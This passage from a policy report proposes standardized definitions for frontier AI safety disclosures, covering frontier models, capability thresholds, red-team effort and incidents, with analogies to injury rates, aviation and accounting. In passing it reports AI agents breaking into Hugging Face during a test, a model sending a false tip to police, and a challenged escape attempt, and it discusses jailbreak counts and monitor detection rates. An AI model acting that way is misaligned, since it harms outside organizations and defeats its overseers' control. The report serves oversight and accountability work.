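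These principles come from financial and sustainability reporting, and they would help an investor find out who on a company's board is responsible for AI risk. They would help less with comparing virology scores, because two labs could both fill in a box marked "biological risk" and each keep its own method the same every year, yet still use different tests from each other. The recommendations are useful for deciding which readers a definition should serve. An investor may need an incident rate for the whole company, while a safety researcher needs one for each model.

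### The cost of leaving definitions for later

Legislators can create a reporting duty and leave an agency to define its key term, as Congress did when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. Companies in sectors such as energy and health care would have to report a "covered cyber incident" within 72 hours, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency first had to decide which incidents and companies the law covered.

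The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to more than 316,000 organizations. Many companies objected that it was too broad. The final rule was due in October 2025, but the agency postponed it. In March 2026, four years after the law passed, the meaning of "covered cyber incident" was still unsettled, and no company had to report one under the law.

Congress had set deadlines for that rule, so the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for defining a substantial modification may not be met. SB 53 avoided this problem for incidents by defining them in the law itself. The definition has serious gaps, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials could at least apply it, and legislators could see what it left out. A federal law could do the same by including a basic definition that applies until the agency replaces it. Labs would then have to report incidents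 even if the agency took four years to write its own definition.

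## What would standardized definitions have to contain?

The definitions below are draft wording for anyone setting a common standard. They are this report's own proposal, and no lab or regulator has adopted them. They reuse figures from existing laws where possible, and borrow from older systems for workplace injury rates, aviation accident reports and company accounts.

### Lessons from other fields

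American employers can calculate their injury rate with a formula from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management*:

injury rate = recorded cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

The 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Only hours worked count, so a company can't lower its rate by including paid holidays. In the Bureau's example, a machinery manufacturer has 7 cases in 400,000 hours, a rate of 3.5. The average is 4.5 for its industry but 6.5 for firms of its size in that industry, so how far its rate is below average depends on which firms it compares itself with.

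The formula would mean little if each employer decided what to record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria* requires employers to record a work-related injury if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off, restricted duties, a job transfer or medical treatment beyond first aid. They must also record a few diagnoses, such as a broken bone, in every case. The regulation lists every treatment that counts as first aid, which includes butterfly bandages but not stitches, whether a doctor or a colleague provides it. Employers must record a case if a doctor recommends time off, even if the employee comes to work anyway, which removes one reason to press injured people to return. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also publishes answers about unclear cases. For example, it treats an injury as work-related if a maintenance worker gets hurt while cleaning the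 company's car park.

A standard for AI incidents should count consequences that an outsider could check, and it should come with published rulings on doubtful cases. The analogy with workplace injuries is weakest on detection, because employers rarely miss a broken arm but labs can easily miss an incident. Hours are also a less consistent measure of work for AI, because one agent may do in an hour what another does in ten.

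The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) sets out aviation's international definitions of an accident and a near miss. An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or it goes missing. A near miss, called a "serious incident", is an event with a high probability of an accident, such as a take-off from a closed runway. Hong Kong's accident investigators, the AAIA, judge that probability by considering the most credible way the event could have got worse and how effective the remaining defences were. AI labs could assess their near misses the same way, although they have no long record of past disasters to show how an AI accident develops.

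The aviation definitions have a gap that AI definitions should avoid. They cover only the time from when someone boards for a flight until everyone has left. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, objects in *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023) that this excludes events such as a 2013 fire on a parked, empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow. The fire started above the cabin ceiling, where it would have been hard to put out in flight, but no international rule required an investigation. An AI definition limited to products released to customers would leave out the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

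Even in aviation, two organizations can count the same year's accidents differently. The table compares totals from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, with those in the *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

| | ICAO, 2024 | ICAO, 2025 | IATA, 2024 | IATA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
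| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

A standardized definition has to fix the scope and minimum severity of what is counted, as well as its name. ICAO's accident total for 2025 is two-thirds higher than IATA's. IATA generally counts a nonfatal accident only if the aircraft is a write-off or needs repairs costing more than $1 million or a tenth of its value, whichever is lower. The two organizations also disagree about whether fatal accidents became rarer. ICAO's figures are for scheduled flights, while IATA's can include charters, which may explain some of the difference.

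Company accounting provides a model for handling changes over time. Many countries use the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*. A company that chooses to change an accounting policy must recalculate the earlier figures it presents as if it had always used the new policy, explain why the new policy is better, and show how much each figure changed. It must also correct material errors in earlier figures. But if new information changes an estimate, the company adjusts only its current and future figures. Recalculations can't use hindsight, so a company correcting last year's sick-leave costs must ignore a bad flu season that came afterwards.

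These distinctions work well for AI disclosures. When OpenAI changed the grader for SEC-bench Pro, it changed its method, so earlier models would need new scores. When it corrected Astra's HealthBench results, it fixed an error, so its change log should show the old and new figures. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" for misalignment risk was a new estimate, so the earlier rating should stand. An accountant can usually recalculate old figures from stored records, but a lab can retest an old model only if it has kept the model and its safeguards. It can't repeat a human red-teaming exercise, because the testers have learned from the first one. The accounting standard makes an exception where restatement is impracticable, and labs would need it more often than companies do.

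### Frontier model

A standard could define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that either took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the training of any model it builds on, or scores above a published reference level on any shared test of dangerous ability. The definition would apply from the first day anyone uses the model for work, inside or outside the lab.

The 10^26 figure comes from the American state laws. To find smaller models that belong in the definition, labs would run the shared tests on any model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and on any model that learned from a frontier model's outputs. For each frontier model, the lab would publish:

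- one identifier for the weights and another for the safeguards and settings used with them;
- the models it builds on or learned from;
- the compute for original training, later training and generating training data, as three separate figures with error ranges;
- the dates of first internal and first outside use, and what staff use it for;
- the share of the lab's total usage that it handles.

Standardized definitions would have to include consistent model identifiers. Reuel and colleagues found that one model can appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". A lab would issue a new identifier whenever the weights changed. It would publish a new report once the training since its last report exceeded 10% of the earlier total, or when a score on a shared test rose by more than the margin of error.

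The compute total would include each training run once, so a lab that merged two fine-tuned copies of the same base model would not count the base model's training twice. A company that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would also have a frontier model, but would only need to report what it had changed. Labs that consider exact compute figures a trade secret could publish a range, such as 1–2×10^26, and give the regulator the exact number.

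The hard case is a small distilled model, which can fall far below every legal threshold. Under the draft, the lab would have to run the shared tests because the model learned from a frontier model. If the model scored above the reference level on any of them, the lab would need to write a full report. Otherwise, the lab would only need to list the model and its scores.

### Capability threshold

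Under this draft definition, a model reaches a capability threshold if, after a serious effort to draw out its ability, it would raise a stated group's chance of completing a stated harmful task by at least a stated amount, compared with a fixed baseline.

This definition is a form with blanks, and a lab would have to fill in every one. The example is for known biological weapons.

| Field | What the lab states | Example |
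|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skills, money and time | A biology graduate with $20,000 and six months |
| Task | Where it starts and ends | From obtaining a known agent to releasing it |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries or damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in SB 53 |
| Baseline | Tools and date | Textbooks and search engines, without generative AI |
| Size of effect | Success rates with and without the model | A rise of at least 5 percentage points |
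| Evidence rule | How probable each verdict requires the ability to be | "Met" above 50%, "not ruled out" from 10% to 50%, "not met" below 10% |
| Decision | Who decides and who can object | A named executive and an outside reviewer, with any disagreement published |

Labs need to give the success rates both with and without the model, because the ratio alone can mislead. A model that raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and one that raises it from 10% to 30% both triple it, but the first adds one success for every 500 attempts and the second adds one for every five.

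The three verdicts would separate a precautionary rating, such as Astra's High in biology, from a confident one, such as its Critical in cybersecurity.

Most of this would be new to the labs' frameworks. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

The definition must also specify how to assess equally dangerous models that two labs release a month apart. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors' models could weaken standards across the industry. Under the draft, both models would reach the threshold, because the baseline excludes all generative AI. The second lab could still state how much its model adds to what is already public and consider this when deciding whether to release it.

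### Red-team effort

A draft definition of red-team effort is the time people spend, and the number of attempts software makes, trying to get a stated forbidden result from one version of a model with a stated set of safeguards.

Time spent rating answers, training testers or writing reports wouldn't count. As with workplace injuries, labs would report the hours people actually worked, not the hours in their contracts. The required fields are:

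- hours by testers' skill, and by whether they could see only the product, the design of the safeguards or the model's reasoning;
- the number of testers, the median time per tester and the longest time anyone spent;
- automated attempts, with the computing used by both the attacking software and the model under attack;
- which safeguards were on, including account bans;
- the rule for success, written before testing began;
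- the number of distinct techniques found at each level of severity, and how long each took to find;
- how the lab paid the testers.

For severity, labs could start with Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, but other kinds of misuse would need their own.

Testing effort is hard to measure when a person supervises attack software. Suppose a tester spends two hours setting up a program, which then runs for 20 hours and sends 100,000 prompts before it finds a jailbreak. A lab that wanted its safeguards to look strong could say they withstood 22 hours of attack, while a critic could say they failed after two. Under a standardized definition, the lab would report two person-hours and 100,000 attempts in a separate row for people working with software, without ever converting attempts into hours.

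### Incident

In this draft definition, an incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, or someone's misuse or theft of a model, either harms a person or organization, or gets past a control and leaves at most one working defence against serious harm. Events in tests and internal use count, unless the model does only what the test was meant to provoke and nothing reaches the outside world.

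Labs would give each incident a level for the harm it did.

| Level | Harm done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An attack shuts down a national payment system for days |
| 3 | Any death or serious injury, or over $10 million in damage | An agent disables hospital equipment and a patient dies |
| 2 | Unauthorized entry to an outside system, or other substantial harm below level 3 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
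| 1 | Minor cost or nuisance | Claude sends a false tip to the police |
| 0 | None, but a near miss | Thieves copy a model's weights, and police recover them unused |

The lab would also assign a level to the worst harm that could credibly have followed, so the stolen weights might get a 0 for actual harm and a 4 for potential harm. Dollar figures alone wouldn't be enough. In 2025, IATA stopped using its rate of destroyed aircraft after noticing that owners sometimes left aircraft unrepaired for economic reasons, not because the damage was severe.

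Besides the two levels, each entry would include the model's identifier, the date of the event, the date the lab learned of it, and who noticed it. The lab would report the number of events separately from the number of people or organizations affected, so nobody would have to decide whether one test run that affects three companies is one incident or three.

Each yearly total would also need a denominator and the share of planted events that the lab's monitors caught. The denominator would be agent-hours for unauthorized actions and active accounts for misuse. Agent-hours would include only time spent working on a task, just as the injury rate includes only time at work. Labs would also state for how many of those hours the agents had access to outside systems.

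American employers record an injury in the year it happened, even if the employee is still off work the next year. Labs should date incidents the same way. If a lab finds five events from 2025 while reviewing old logs in 2026, it should add them to its 2025 total, so that a thorough search doesn't make 2026 look worse.

The escape that a researcher challenged Claude Mythos to attempt is hard to classify. The escape itself wouldn't count under the draft, because it was the purpose of the test. Anything Mythos did beyond the challenge would count if it affected the outside world or left at most one defence against serious harm. The same rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't meant its agents to attack another company.

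### Rules for all four terms

Every lab would run a small set of identical tests alongside its own. The standard would fix the questions, tools, grader, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and labs would report refusals separately. The body in charge would keep the questions secret and replace only a fifth of them each year, so that results on the rest could be compared from year to year.

A lab that changed a method would run a bridge study, testing at least three models under both the old and the new version. If it couldn't, it would say why and start a new series of results.

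Each definition would have a version number, a date and a log explaining each change. Stelling and colleagues note that without such logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

Labs would publish their results in machine-readable tables as well as in prose. The database built by Reuel and colleagues already has a suitable format. Software could then warn readers, for example, that two virology scores came from different answer formats. In the database's current records, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

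**Confidential details.** A lab could withhold hazardous information from the public if it showed that information to a regulator or another trusted outsider. The STREAM reporting standard already works this way. When Reed and colleagues applied it, they accepted a third party's confirmation in place of sensitive details. The public table would list the entry as "withheld" and name whoever had checked it.

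The definitions would have to require an outside check, in which a reviewer chosen by someone other than the lab reruns a sample of the tests and inspects the incident logs. The reviewer would report who paid for the review, what access they had, and what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training. Staufer and colleagues include this last item in their template for audit reports. Requiring a check doesn't guarantee that one will appear. IATA found published final reports for only 63% of aviation accidents from 2019 to 2023, so the table should also show which checks are overdue.

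### Two labs in the template

Suppose two labs publish the figures in the first two columns below. Lab A looks at least as safe as Lab B in every row. The other columns show what happens when both labs fill in the template.

| | Lab A, as published | Lab B, as published | Lab A, in the template | Lab B, in the template | Who looks safer now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models assessed | All | All | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Lab B |
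| Biological weapons threshold | Not met | Met | Not ruled out (30%) | Not ruled out (20%) | Undecidable |
| Virology test | 52% | 61% | 52–70% | 61% | Undecidable |
| Red-teaming | 6,000 hours, no jailbreaks | 900 hours, 2 jailbreaks | 60 expert hours, none | 900 expert hours, 2 | Undecidable |
| Incidents | 3 | 14 | 2.4 per million agent-hours | 1.4 per million agent-hours | Lab B |

Lab A had counted only its largest model as a frontier model. The draft definition also includes a distilled model that does well on the shared tests and a stronger model that only staff use. Lab A hadn't assessed either.

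A standardized definition would have to state how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before a lab reports the threshold as "met". For example, Lab A might estimate a 30% chance that its model has crossed the threshold but report "met" only above 50%. Lab B might estimate a 20% chance for its own model but report "met" unless the chance is below 10%. Only Lab B would then report "met", although under either lab's rule both models would get the same verdict. Both percentages are rough, so Lab A's higher one doesn't show that its model is more dangerous.

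Both labs tested their models on the same 300 virology questions. Lab A's model got 156 right and refused 54, which Lab A counted as wrong. Lab B tested a helpful-only model that refused nothing and got 183 right. To beat that score, Lab A's model would have needed to answer at least 28 of the 54 refused questions correctly. Lab A could find out whether it is able to by testing a helpful-only version.

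**Red-teaming.** Lab A's testers found no jailbreaks, but they spent 5,940 of their 6,000 hours rating answers and only 60 on expert attacks. Lab B's experts attacked for all 900 hours and found one jailbreak every 450 hours on average. If Lab A's safeguards were as strong as Lab B's, and jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, 60 hours of attacks would have an 88% chance of finding none (e^(−60/450)). If Lab A's safeguards were ten times easier to break, the chance would still be 26%. Lab A's result is therefore weak evidence about which safeguards are stronger.

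**Incidents.** Lab A had published only the three events that involved customers, but it knew of 12 in 5 million agent-hours, including tests and internal use. Lab B had already published all 14 that it knew of, in 10 million agent-hours. Lab A's monitors caught 6 of 20 planted events, while Lab B's caught 16 of 20. Allowing for undetected events, Lab A probably had about 40, or 8 per million agent-hours, and Lab B about 17.5, or 1.8 per million. If the planted events were as easy to detect as real ones, Lab A's true rate is very likely higher than Lab B's, but with so few events it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13 times as high.

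Lab B now leads in two rows, and three are undecided. A customer worried mainly about agents misbehaving would have a reason to prefer Lab B. Someone worried about biological weapons would need more evidence, and the template shows which tests would provide it.

### What would it cost?

The paperwork would be cheap for a large lab. If each release took 60 working days of staff time and 40 of outside review, at $2,000 a day, it would cost $200,000. A lab with four releases a year and $500 million in annual revenue would spend $800,000 a year, or 0.16% of its revenue. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the more expensive parts, such as computing time for the shared tests, storing old models, and hiring skilled red-teamers for long enough to learn something. Waiting for a reviewer could also delay a release, which might cost a lab more than everything else.

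Labs may still resist filling in another form. Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in documentation by hand duplicates work, and that earlier schemes that relied on it didn't spread widely. Testing software already records most of the settings the template covers, so it could fill in many fields automatically.

Labs already publish some of what standardized definitions would have to contain. METR noted that every safety policy in its first comparison, in August 2024, used capability thresholds and committed the lab to testing for them.

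| Term | Some labs already publish | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Name, release date, some safeguards | Training compute, parent models, internal use |
| Capability threshold | Actor, task and sometimes baseline | Size of effect, probability, what would change the verdict |
| Red-team effort | Total hours or attempts, results of some campaigns | Hours by skill, longest individual effort |
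| Incident | Accounts of single events | Near misses, detection rate, agent-hours |

Missing settings are a particular problem in labs' own results. Reuel and colleagues looked at cases where both a lab and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the result, while the labs had filled in none.

### Which differences would remain?

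*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that persist because experts disagree from those that persist because organizations don't apply what experts already agree on. Common definitions mainly help with the second kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Two labs could therefore estimate "size of effect" carefully and honestly and still differ tenfold.

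The labs' products also differ. An agent that writes code all day has more opportunities to enter someone else's system than a chatbot that helps with homework, and a rate per agent-hour only partly corrects for this. Open-weight developers would still have to enter "unknown" in fields such as agent-hours.

Chance would also affect comparisons between labs, especially for the worst harms, so the lab with the lowest incident rate could still be the one that has a disaster. In aviation, ICAO counted fewer airline accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.
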